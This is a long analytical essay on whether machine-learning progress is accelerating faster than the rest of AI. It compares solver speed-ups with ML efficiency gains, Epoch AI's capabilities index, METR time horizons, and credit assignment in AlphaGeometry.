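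Bixby's benchmark gives another reason for doubt. It had 1,892 problems, with a limit of 30,000 seconds each. Even if the oldest version had run out of time on every problem, the roughly 680,000-fold gain that doubling implies would mean that the newest version solved the whole set in about 83 seconds. The total gain probably comes from multiplying the gains between successive versions. Andrea Lodi's direct comparison of CPLEX from 1991 and 2007 found an average speed-up of only 68-fold, or 30% a year.

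Koch and colleagues expect diminishing returns because each new idea now helps a smaller set of problems, but they report that every release still brings significant gains. Hardware may also start to matter in a new way. In 2020 they knew of no leading optimiser that used graphics processors, the chips on which most neural networks train. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), those chips are now increasingly effective on linear programs. When a method is redesigned for a new chip, the speedup is hard to credit to either algorithms or hardware, since the new method might be slower than the old one on an older machine.

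### The 2026 competitions

The newest competition results show who is ahead, but not how fast the field is moving. KIT (2026), the German university behind the parallel solver Mallob, reports these results from the 2026 SAT Competition:

| Track | Processor cores | Time limit per problem | Problems the winner solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
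| Cloud | 800 | 200 seconds | 301 |

Solvers can use up to 5,000 core-seconds (cores multiplied by seconds) per problem in the main track, 32,000 in the parallel track and 160,000 in the cloud track. Moving from the parallel track to the cloud track multiplies the computation by five and yields one more solved problem, although the answers arrive sooner. A laboratory therefore couldn't expect to solve many more problems by spending more on computers.

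The 276 is not comparable with the winning totals of earlier years. The organisers of the SAT Competition (2025) required each team in the main track to submit 20 new problems, and moved that track to different computers. Biere, Fleury and Froleyks (2023) note that in recent years at least 75% of the problems had been new. If the problems get harder as fast as solvers improve, the winning total stays the same.

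Organisers sometimes make competition problems harder. Pseudo-Boolean solvers handle an extension of SAT in which conditions can give variables different weights. According to CRIL's *Benchmarks selection*, the committee for the 2026 pseudo-Boolean competition limited easy problems because solvers had finished many of the 2025 problems very quickly. Those quick finishes are a sign of progress, but changing the mix of problems means that scores from the two years can't be compared directly to measure it.

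In theorem proving, the program Vampire won every proving category of the 2026 CASC competition, according to *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026* (2026) by FORSYTE, a research group that helps develop Vampire. These wins show that Vampire beat its current rivals, which could happen even in a year when no program improved. Rankings of planning programs have the same limitation. Finding out whether such programs are speeding up would require rerunning past winners on a fixed set of problems, as Biere and colleagues did for SAT.

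### The same measure in machine learning

Hernandez and Brown took this way of measuring progress from traditional computer science and applied it to image recognition. They counted the arithmetic operations that later networks needed in training to match AlexNet, the deep neural network that won the 2012 image contest. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test images. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet to do as well, an efficiency gain of 72% a year.

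The measured gain depends on some details of training. AlexNet's developers trained it for 90 passes through the images, but it had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. If they had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold, or 63% a year. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how much a network changes at each step, which often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

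Their data include the most efficient networks along the way, which allows a crude test for acceleration. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times less computation than AlexNet, a gain of 107% a year. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed about 10 times less than GoogLeNet, a gain of 59% a year. On these figures, progress slowed. Counting only 62 passes for AlexNet reduces the first rate to 72%, so most of the slowdown could come from AlexNet's wasted training, but progress did not accelerate under either count.

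The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used the published results of 231 models from 2012 to 2023, without retraining them, and estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly factor of 1.8 to 6.3.

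### Gains that grow with the size of the model

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind this total gain of 22,000-fold. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation each model then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements saved less than half the computation, and in total the improvements they tested saved less than a factor of 10 at small scale. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain because their effects partly overlapped.

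Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the missing progress appears only in large models. Their main example is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word after another, to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. Transformers improved faster than LSTMs as the researchers increased the computation. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

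They describe this with a function f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) computation to match the old method using C. For an ordinary improvement, f(C) is constant, but for the switch to Transformers it grows with scale. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023 models, the gain from LSTMs to early Transformers is a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or a factor of 2.1 a year.

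Gundlach and colleagues compare their yearly factor of 2.1 with the 2.83 for Ho and colleagues, but this exaggerates the disagreement. They get 2.1 by spreading the total gain over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023. Spreading Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain over the same eleven years gives a yearly factor of about 2.5.

The gains are much smaller at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that models trained with 10¹⁶ operations became perhaps 20 times more efficient, or about 31% a year, which isn't far above the 22% for mixed-integer optimisers. Much of machine learning's lead on this measure therefore benefits organisations that can afford to train large models.

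Their results also show that efficiency gains are hard to define, because the measured gain depends on the baseline architecture. Suppose a laboratory discovers nothing new but trains a larger Transformer every year. Its method becomes more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, because f(C) grows with C, but no more efficient relative to dense Transformers, the standard kind. For a modern Transformer, Gundlach and colleagues calculate an apparent gain of about 63% a year against LSTMs and zero against dense Transformers.

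The main weakness of this analysis is that it extrapolates from small models. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the estimates extend their trends to training runs many thousands of times larger, so a small error in the slope would change the results a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a carefully tuned LSTM might do better than estimated.

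### Estimates from 2026

Newer publications have widened the range. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At 60, the requirement would halve every two months and fall by a factor of about 6 × 10¹⁷ in a decade. No long record shows anything similar; Ho and colleagues found a 22,000-fold gain. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a factor of 3 in its own calculation but also mentions a newer estimate of 6 from "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies on a study from 2024.

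*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) concludes that the most capable models improved mainly through more computation, not better algorithms. Below the frontier, however, the computation needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. This seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who found small gains at small scale, but "small" may refer to different sizes in the two studies. A commercial model well behind the best can still be enormous compared with a network of 30 million parameters.

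The yearly factors rise in order of publication, from 1.7 for images to 2.7 for language and then to 6, but this doesn't establish acceleration because they describe different tasks over overlapping periods. The estimates also depend heavily on the method used. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a statistical study by Erdil and Besiroglu of the same image benchmark that Hernandez and Brown used. The study found that the required computation halved every 9 months instead of every 16, which raises the yearly factor from 1.7 to 2.5. Its confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, which includes the earlier estimate, so the two results don't conflict.

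### Training a model and solving a problem

The main estimates on each side look like this:

| Task | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 9-fold | 12% |
| SAT solving (rough, from Fichte and colleagues) | About 20 years | 20- to 40-fold | 16–20% |
| Mixed-integer optimisation (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 50-fold | 22% |
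| Small language models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | 20-fold | 31% |
| Image recognition (Hernandez and Brown) | 2012–2019 | 44-fold | 72% |
| Large language models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | 3,360-fold | 109% |
| Language models (Ho and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | 22,000-fold | 169%, from the 8.4-month halving time |

Every machine learning rate is higher than every long-run solver rate. This supports the claim that ML improves faster, but less firmly than it appears, because the two sets of rates measure different kinds of resource use.

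The ML figures measure training, which a developer does once before millions of people use the model, whereas the solver figures measure the computation needed to answer each question. The closest equivalent for a language model is inference, the computation it uses to produce an answer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that training and inference efficiency have improved at similar rates, but cautions that its inference estimate depends on two benchmarks and a small group of open models over a short period.

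How unsolved problems are counted makes a bigger difference. Of the 240 problems in the newest benchmark that Koch and colleagues used, the old optimisers could not solve 149 within a day, even on a modern computer. The new ones typically needed 104 seconds. The 50-fold average leaves out all 149, because a speed-up can't be calculated for a problem that the old program did not finish.

One way to include problems that the old program failed to solve in time is to assume it finished exactly at the time limit. With a one-hour limit, the average speed-up on this benchmark is 37-fold, or 20% a year. With a 24-hour limit, it is 335-fold, or 34% a year. Some scoring systems also penalize failures. If each failure counts as 100 times the 24-hour limit, the speed-up becomes 8,125-fold, or 57% a year. Koch and colleagues refuse to choose among these figures because anyone can inflate them by changing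 the scoring rules.

Machine learning researchers handle the same difficulty in the opposite way. The 3,360-fold gain implies that an LSTM would need about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to match a 2023 model. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from a trend line and didn't train an LSTM at anywhere near that scale. The ML estimate therefore includes tasks far beyond what the old method ever achieved, while the solver estimate excludes them, which makes ML's gains look larger by comparison. There is no simple correction, because optimisation has no equally regular law for predicting how long an old program would need on a problem it has never solved.

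None of these rates adjusts for the amount of effort behind it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites headcount growth of roughly 140% a year at AI laboratories since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Optimisation has also attracted new effort. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists new solvers since 2019 from Cardinal Operations, Alibaba, Huawei and Lenovo, some of which already rank near the top of public benchmarks.

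### Two periods on each side

To test for acceleration, each side needs a rate for an earlier period and another for a later one. A few of the records can be split that way:

| Side | Task | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of AI | Linear programming | 23% (1997–2001) | 12% (2001–2020) |
| Rest of AI | Mixed-integer optimisation | 64% (1997–2002) | 17% (2002–2012) |
| Rest of AI | SAT solving | 15% (2007–2009) | 56% (2009–2011) |
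| ML | Image recognition | 72–107% (2012–2014) | 59% (2014–2019) |

Progress sped up only in SAT solving, which has the shortest record. Progress in optimisation slowed in the early 2000s, before the deep learning boom, and the later figures show no clear sign of another slowdown. A slowdown during the boom could have supported the claim about ML even if ML's own rate had held steady. Gains in the image record also slowed in the years when ML was supposed to be pulling ahead.

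The comparison also depends on the choice of scale. Grace notes that steady growth in a chess program's rating requires exponential growth in its speed. Using the same logarithmic measure on both sides fixes the scale but leaves the reference method to be chosen.

For language models, that choice could make algorithmic progress appear to accelerate even without new ideas. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the computing budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. If a Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with compute C as C^0.35, an exponent that roughly reproduces their 63% figure, larger budgets alone multiply that advantage by 1.64 (4.1^0.35) every year. If budgets started growing tenfold a year, the factor would rise to 2.24 (10^0.35), and measured algorithmic progress would rise from 64% to 124% a year.

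## Whether machine learning itself has sped up

Efficiency studies measure how much less computation a known result needs, but people who say that machine learning has sped up usually mean that the best systems gain more ability each year than they did the year before. To check this, researchers have to turn test scores into a rate of progress, and their choice of scale can by itself determine whether progress appears to accelerate.

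### Three scales for one set of scores

Suppose the best image classifier correctly labels 50% of a set of photographs one year, 75% the next and 87.5% the year after.

| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | Slowing |
| Times the error has halved | 0 | 1 | 2 | Steady |
| 1 divided by the error | 2 | 4 | 8 | Accelerating |

All three scales are legitimate. Accuracy measures how many photographs the program gets right. The logarithm of the error tracks what fraction of the remaining mistakes disappears each year. One divided by the error is the average number of photographs per mistake, which matters most to someone who has to step in after each mistake.

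In 2017 the blogger Sarah Constantin (srconstantin) changed her mind about image recognition. She had written that its progress was slowing, because accuracy rose by fewer percentage points each year. But accuracy has to flatten out near 100% however quickly the errors vanish, so she decided that the logarithm of the error was a better measure. On that scale, results on five of the six image tests she plotted clearly improved over time, some in straight lines. So did results on ImageNet, the photograph test behind the 2012 contest.

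Changing only the scale used for ImageNet changed the conclusion from slowing progress to steady progress. Constantin argued that more processors and data would keep bringing steady gains, but that the curve was "not going to bend upward". Her forecast covered narrow tasks such as image recognition, whereas the recent case for acceleration is based on language models, which can each be used for many tasks.

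### Joining many tests into one score

A single test rarely stays useful long enough to reveal a trend. Early language models score close to zero on hard mathematics, and recent ones get almost everything right on easy reading questions. The research organisation Epoch AI gets around this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which joins many tests into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model's score on a test follows this formula:

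score = σ(α·(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. With α = 2, two imaginary models would score as follows:

| | Easy test (D = 1) | Medium test (D = 2) | Hard test (D = 4) |
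|---|---|---|---|
| Older model (C = 2) | 88% | 50% | 2% |
| Newer model (C = 3) | 98% | 88% | 12% |

The two models differ by the same amount of capability in every column, but their scores differ by 38 points on the medium test and only 10 on the others. An old model and a new one can be placed on the same scale even if nobody gave them the same test, as long as a chain of other models with shared tests connects them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, and their program adjusted every capability, difficulty and slope until the formula reproduced those scores as closely as possible. The formula contains no dates, so it doesn't build in any assumption about how capability changes over time.

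The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI's public version sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so a "10% rise" in the index is meaningless. Speeds can still be compared, because if the index gains 8 points a year and later 16, the pace has doubled whatever zero and unit are used.

This scale closely resembles Constantin's. On a single test, capability rises with the logarithm of the ratio of accuracy to error. With α = 1, the image classifier above would gain 1.10 units in the first year and 0.85 in the second. Its progress would slow slightly, then approach a steady pace as errors became rare.

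The forum post *General capability* objects that the distance between points on the index depends on assumptions in the statistical model. It compares the index with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain as going from 85 to 100. The objection is fair for claims about small differences in pace, but it would cancel a doubling only if a point near the top of the scale were worth half as much as one lower down.

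### The break in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks for a change of pace in this index. It covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, but uses only the 17 that set a new record. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to these records, then two lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint. The best fit put it on 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards. The pace therefore increased by about 85%, which Epoch AI's summary rounds up to 90%.

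The evidence for a break is good but not overwhelming. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the data, two lines fit better than one in about 90% of the samples on one standard measure, and in about 80% on another that penalises extra complexity more heavily. The 90% interval for the speed-up is a factor of 1.3 to 3.1.

Epoch AI connects the change with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. But the first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated break and just outside its 90% interval, which ends in August. The method could explain the mismatch. It fits two lines that have to meet, so if scores jumped in September, the lines could only follow the jump by bending before it.

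Epoch AI's own table suggests another reason for caution. The yearly rates below come from the scores of the record-setting models at the start and end of each period.

| Period | From | To | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2021 – Mar 2023 | GLaM (109.0) | GPT-4 (125.8) | 13 |
| Mar 2023 – Feb 2024 | GPT-4 (125.8) | Claude 3 Opus (126.6) | 1 |
| Feb 2024 – Nov 2025 | Claude 3 Opus (126.6) | Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) | 16 |

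On these figures, the frontier moved almost as fast before GPT-4 as it has since early 2024, with hardly any progress in the year between. Someone who believes growth is steady could argue that GPT-4 arrived early, its rivals took a year to catch up, and the old pace then resumed.

The early scores are too uncertain to prove this. The score for GLaM, a Google model, has an interval from 89 to 116 because few of the index's tests cover models that old. But the same uncertainty also weakens the case for acceleration, because the slower of Epoch AI's two lines depends on those early models.

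### Horizons that double

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress in units that are easier to picture. In its original study, it gave models 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and recorded how long each one takes a human expert. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, describe the formula METR fits to the results:

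p = σ(β·(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that a model completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take an expert an hour, but it doesn't necessarily work for an hour itself.

METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ho and colleagues report that METR also noticed a possible change in 2024, when the doubling time fell to about four months. That is a 75% faster pace on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI analyzed the same horizons and found a smaller speed-up of 40%, starting in October 2024.

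The horizons that Epoch AI lists allow a rough check on where these figures come from. They date from before METR enlarged its task set in January 2026.

| Period | From | To | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 – Mar 2023 | A GPT-3 model (9 seconds) | GPT-4 (5.4 minutes) | 6.5 months |
| Mar 2023 – Jun 2024 | GPT-4 (5.4 minutes) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (19 minutes) | 8.5 months |
| Jun 2024 – Nov 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (19 minutes) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (162 minutes) | 5.5 months |
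| Jun 2024 – Nov 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (19 minutes) | Claude Opus 4.5 (289 minutes) | 4.3 months |

The lull after GPT-4 appears here too. But unlike in Epoch AI's index, the recent pace clearly exceeds the pace before GPT-4, so a return to the old trend explains these horizons less well.

The doubling-time estimates are imprecise. The last two rows end with models released five days apart, but their doubling times differ by more than a month. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from under two hours to over twenty.

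The newest horizon measurements are longer and less certain. The website Globaia gives a horizon of roughly 17 hours for April 2026 and notes that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. METR has few tasks that long. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's January 2026 update raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

A simplified example shows how much the estimated horizon depends on a few results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which the horizon for 80% success is about a quarter of the horizon for 50%. In METR's formula, this ratio corresponds to β = 1, and the horizon then equals the length of a task multiplied by the odds of completing it. Suppose all 31 long tasks took exactly eight hours. A model that completed 20 of them would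 have a horizon of 8 × 20/11, or about 14.5 hours. A model that completed 24 would have a horizon of 8 × 24/7, or about 27 hours. Four more successes nearly double the horizon, an increase that would have taken seven months on METR's earlier trend.

Choosing 50% success also makes the horizons longer than they would be at a reliability most employers would accept. This choice matters less for measuring acceleration. If β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same pace.

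### Two steady lines

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) uses a stricter test for acceleration. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date, using only the earlier models. It then measured how well each curve predicted models released over the following six months. A flexible curve that only fits the old data tends to fail this test.

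Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures, which were its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on a programming test called WeirdML. The first three accelerated. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit them best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fit well, so Epoch AI would not commit to a precise growth rate.

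A smooth curve would mean that machine learning is still speeding up, while two straight lines would mean that it sped up once, around late 2024, and has kept a constant pace since.

Later data fit the two lines better. Using scores as they stood on 1 September 2026, Epoch AI reports that the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the pace were still increasing noticeably, the second rate should be clearly higher than the first.

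These lines can also be used to roughly separate the one-off jump from the faster pace. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the older rate. By June 2026, it was about 18 points above a continuation of the older line. The jump accounts for only about a quarter of that gap. If a single innovation had been followed by a return to the old pace, the gap would have stayed at 4.7 points.

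This is a composition effect within machine learning. The frontier sped up because the lead passed from one kind of model to another that improves faster, though each kind improved at a steady rate. Anyone who uses the best model available sees a real acceleration. But it is no reason to expect the pace to keep rising, unless developers find a kind of model that improves even faster.

### Constant returns to growing computation

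Douglas and Verstyuk's finding that the number of AI papers doubles every ten years supports the steady-growth position. They extend the argument to patents and test results. To track test results, they built an index from 8,858 combinations of a task and a data set, much as a stock market index combines many share prices. They report that most of their measures grew exponentially at roughly constant rates over long periods.

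Computing resources double about every two years, so papers and patents have grown only a fifth as fast. Douglas and Verstyuk explain the ratio with a standard formula from economics:

Y = A·K^0.2·L^0.8

In the equation Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8, Y is research output, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers, and A covers everything else. The exponents come from the accounts of research organisations, which pay their staff about 80% of the value they produce. If the number of researchers stays the same, doubling K multiplies output by 2^0.2, or 1.15. Output therefore doubles after five doublings of computing power, which takes ten years.

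Douglas and Verstyuk's own measures of machine learning don't fit this case for steady growth. The index of test results doubles every 2.5 to 3 years, and patents have grown about as fast since 2012. They suspect that the computing power devoted to AI grew faster than computing in general. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train neural networks, and its revenue rose from the equivalent of 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. They also cite estimates that the computation used to train landmark models doubled every 18 months before 2010 and every 6 months from 2010 to 2022.

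Under the formula, five doublings take 7.5 years at the earlier rate and 2.5 years at the later one, which is close to what the index of test results shows. On this reading, machine learning accelerated around 2010 because developers started adding computing power faster, while the return on each doubling stayed constant.

The index has two other limitations as evidence against acceleration. It rises when researchers introduce new tests as well as when systems do better on existing ones, so it partly measures the growth of the field, as a count of papers does. Its 14 yearly values also run only from 2009 to 2022, which is too early to show a break in 2024.

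### Reasoning as a passing boost

Ge and colleagues accept that reasoning caused the recent gains but doubt that the gains will continue. They argue that technologies often improve quickly at first and then level off. In their account, ordinary language models improved exponentially while developers could afford to keep enlarging them, and reasoning took over as that growth faded. Progress would flatten without another breakthrough.

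They first fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models. Such a curve steepens until it reaches half its final level, then flattens. In their best fit, this turning point fell on 6 June 2025, so growth had apparently begun to slow before they published. The S-curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

That comparison is less damaging to METR than it looks, because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, which makes the models with the longest horizons count far more than the rest. A 50% error on GPT-4's horizon is less than 3 minutes, while a 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's is 16 minutes. METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a given percentage counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits optimise different things and aren't directly comparable.

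Newer models have also exceeded the ceiling implied by the S-curve. An S-curve reaches half of its ceiling at its turning point, which here falls around June 2025. The record-setting horizons around then were 91 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April and 137 minutes for GPT-5 in August, which implies a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, reached an estimated 4.8 hours in November 2025. The April 2026 reading of 17 hours is uncertain, but even half of it would be far above the ceiling.

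Their second model is harder to dismiss. It treats the horizon as a product:

h = γ₁·base·(1 + γ₂·reasoning)

The base and reasoning parts each follow an S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. When the model is fitted to the same data, the base part passes its turning point in November 2024 and the reasoning part in June 2026. Growth measured in minutes is near its fastest around a turning point, so the records up to June 2026 can't rule this model out.

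Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves can look exponential for a long time before it levels off. On a logarithmic scale, however, a pure product of S-curves can never speed up. An S-curve's growth rate is proportional to the distance left to its ceiling, so it falls from the start, and the growth rate of a product is the sum of its curves' falling rates. The "1 +" in the fitted version allows a temporary acceleration, because the reasoning part contributes almost nothing at first and then grows quickly. Their view is therefore compatible with an acceleration in 2024, and the disagreement is about how long the faster pace will last. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile such forecasts are.

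### False alarms

A search for breaks will sometimes find one where nothing changed. Ho and colleagues measured how often their method does this by testing it on simulated data, where they knew when progress sped up. The simulated models improve along a straight line and then suddenly improve two, four or eight times as fast, while tests get harder at a steady pace. They added noise, generated the scores the models would get, and fitted two lines to the estimated capabilities of the leading models. The method flagged an acceleration if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

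With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within about three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was about 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

Then they simulated histories with no acceleration. The method still raised an alarm in 38% of them on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If half of 200 histories contained a real doubling and the method caught every one, it would raise 100 correct alarms and 38 false ones, so 72% of its alarms would be correct. If only a fifth contained a doubling, it would raise 40 correct alarms and about 61 false ones, so most of its alarms would be false.

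Applied to real models, the method found a break in April 2024, after which the pace was 1.95 times as fast. This is just short of the factor of two that Ho and colleagues had set as their threshold, so it did not qualify as an acceleration under their rule. The difference between 1.95 and 2 matters little, but the result is a reason not to treat the break as settled on this evidence alone. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

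The simulations also assume an abrupt change. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a shorter account of the same work, notes that a real acceleration might be more gradual, which would require other methods.

METR's horizons and the mathematics index add some support, but they aren't fully independent checks. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. The two measures cover many of the same models, so one unusually good or bad release can shift both. The mathematics index also shares tests with Epoch AI's main index.

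### When the tests and the records change

Problems with the tests can make progress look faster or slower than it is. Saturation usually hides progress. Margondai and colleagues cite a study that found the official answer key was wrong for 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. A model that knew every correct answer could therefore score only about 93.5%, and improvements near that level would hardly show in the score.

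Replacing saturated tests with harder ones restores room for improvement but makes the scale less stable. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet. When Epoch AI adds data and refits the index, the scores of older models can change substantially. Meta's LLaMA-7B, from 2023, scores 91.4 in one edition of Epoch AI's table and 96.0 in a later one, while the two reference models stay at 130 and 150 by definition. Such changes can alter the slope of the early trend and therefore the measured acceleration.

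Leaked questions inflate scores. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real faults in published software. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence that models given only a description of a fault find the faulty files much more often in the test's software projects than in others, which suggests that they have memorised parts of the test's projects. By one estimate, leaked solutions and weak checks inflated success rates several times over. A constant amount of leakage raises scores without changing their trend on a logarithmic scale. Leakage can look like acceleration only if it gets worse over time, which could happen as developers train on more of the internet.

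New questions avoid the problem. Google DeepMind's systems earned 28 of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and 35 at the 2025 contest, where every question was new. But two annual results give only one rate of improvement, and detecting acceleration requires comparing at least two rates.

Counting only record-setting models also adds bias, because a record depends partly on luck and on the number of attempts. Suppose every model has the same true ability and each measured score has a random error of about 2 points. On average, the best of 5 models would score about 2.3 points above the true level, and the best of 20 about 3.7 points above it. If companies started releasing four times as many models a year, the record would rise without any real progress. Epoch AI allowed for this in its April report by repeating the analysis with only the main numbered releases, and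 with daily values that don't depend on how many models came out, and its conclusions held.

Some recent records also come from models that use more computation for each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 on Epoch AI's index and the ordinary version scores 158.7, a difference equal to about two and a half months of progress at the current pace. The gain is useful to anyone willing to pay for it, but it comes partly from the extra computation.

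The biggest limitation is the range of abilities the tests cover. A single score can also hide specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on SWE-bench than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test involving images, while some of Google's models did the reverse.

The acceleration may be equally uneven. The three measures that sped up in Epoch AI's April report consist mostly of mathematics and programming, two areas that companies have deliberately tried to improve. On WeirdML, where a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best, which indicates steady progress. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that the measures differ because programs can automatically check answers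 in mathematics and code, and developers use these checks to train reasoning models by trial and error. Progress on tasks without such checks may have sped up much less.

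## Systems that combine learning with symbolic methods

Machine learning progress seems to have accelerated most in mathematics and programming, where learned and symbolic programs often work together. Attributing such a system's progress to ML or to the rest of AI requires deciding how much credit each part deserves. Reasonable ways of dividing the credit can give opposite answers about whether ML is accelerating faster than AI as a whole.

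### AlphaGeometry and three ways to share the credit

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program that proves geometry theorems, is a convenient case because its developers also tested some of its parts separately. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on 30 problems from International Mathematical Olympiads held since 2000. The program's symbolic engine starts from the facts in a problem and applies rules of geometry and algebra until it reaches the conclusion or runs out of new facts. If it runs out, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the engine tries again.

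For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, it helps to add the midpoint of the third side. A line from the opposite corner to that midpoint splits the triangle into two identical halves, and the rest is routine deduction. The engine does this deduction well but cannot choose which of infinitely many points to add.

| Method | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
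| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Older symbolic engine | 7 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine, which adds algebra | 14 |
| The same engine with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| The same engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

How many of AlphaGeometry's 25 solved problems should be credited to machine learning depends on how credit is assigned. Labeling the whole system machine learning because it contains a language model credits learning with all 25. Another method is to remove the language model and count how many fewer problems the system solves. The symbolic engine alone solves 14, so this method credits learning with 11. But a language model alone solves none, so the same method credits the engine with all 25. The credit for the two parts then adds up to 36 problems, though the system solved only 25.

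The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, avoids this double counting. It adds the parts in every possible order and averages what each part contributes:

learning: ½·[(0 − 0) + (25 − 14)] = 5.5

engine: ½·[(14 − 0) + (25 − 0)] = 19.5

Learning did everything according to the label, but the engine did more than three times as much according to the Shapley value.

The zero for a language model alone may be too low, because it comes from GPT-4, a general-purpose model. The published results include no score for AlphaGeometry's own model without the engine. That model was first trained on 100 million complete proofs, so it might be able to write some itself. If it solved 5 problems alone, learning's Shapley value would rise from 5.5 to 8.

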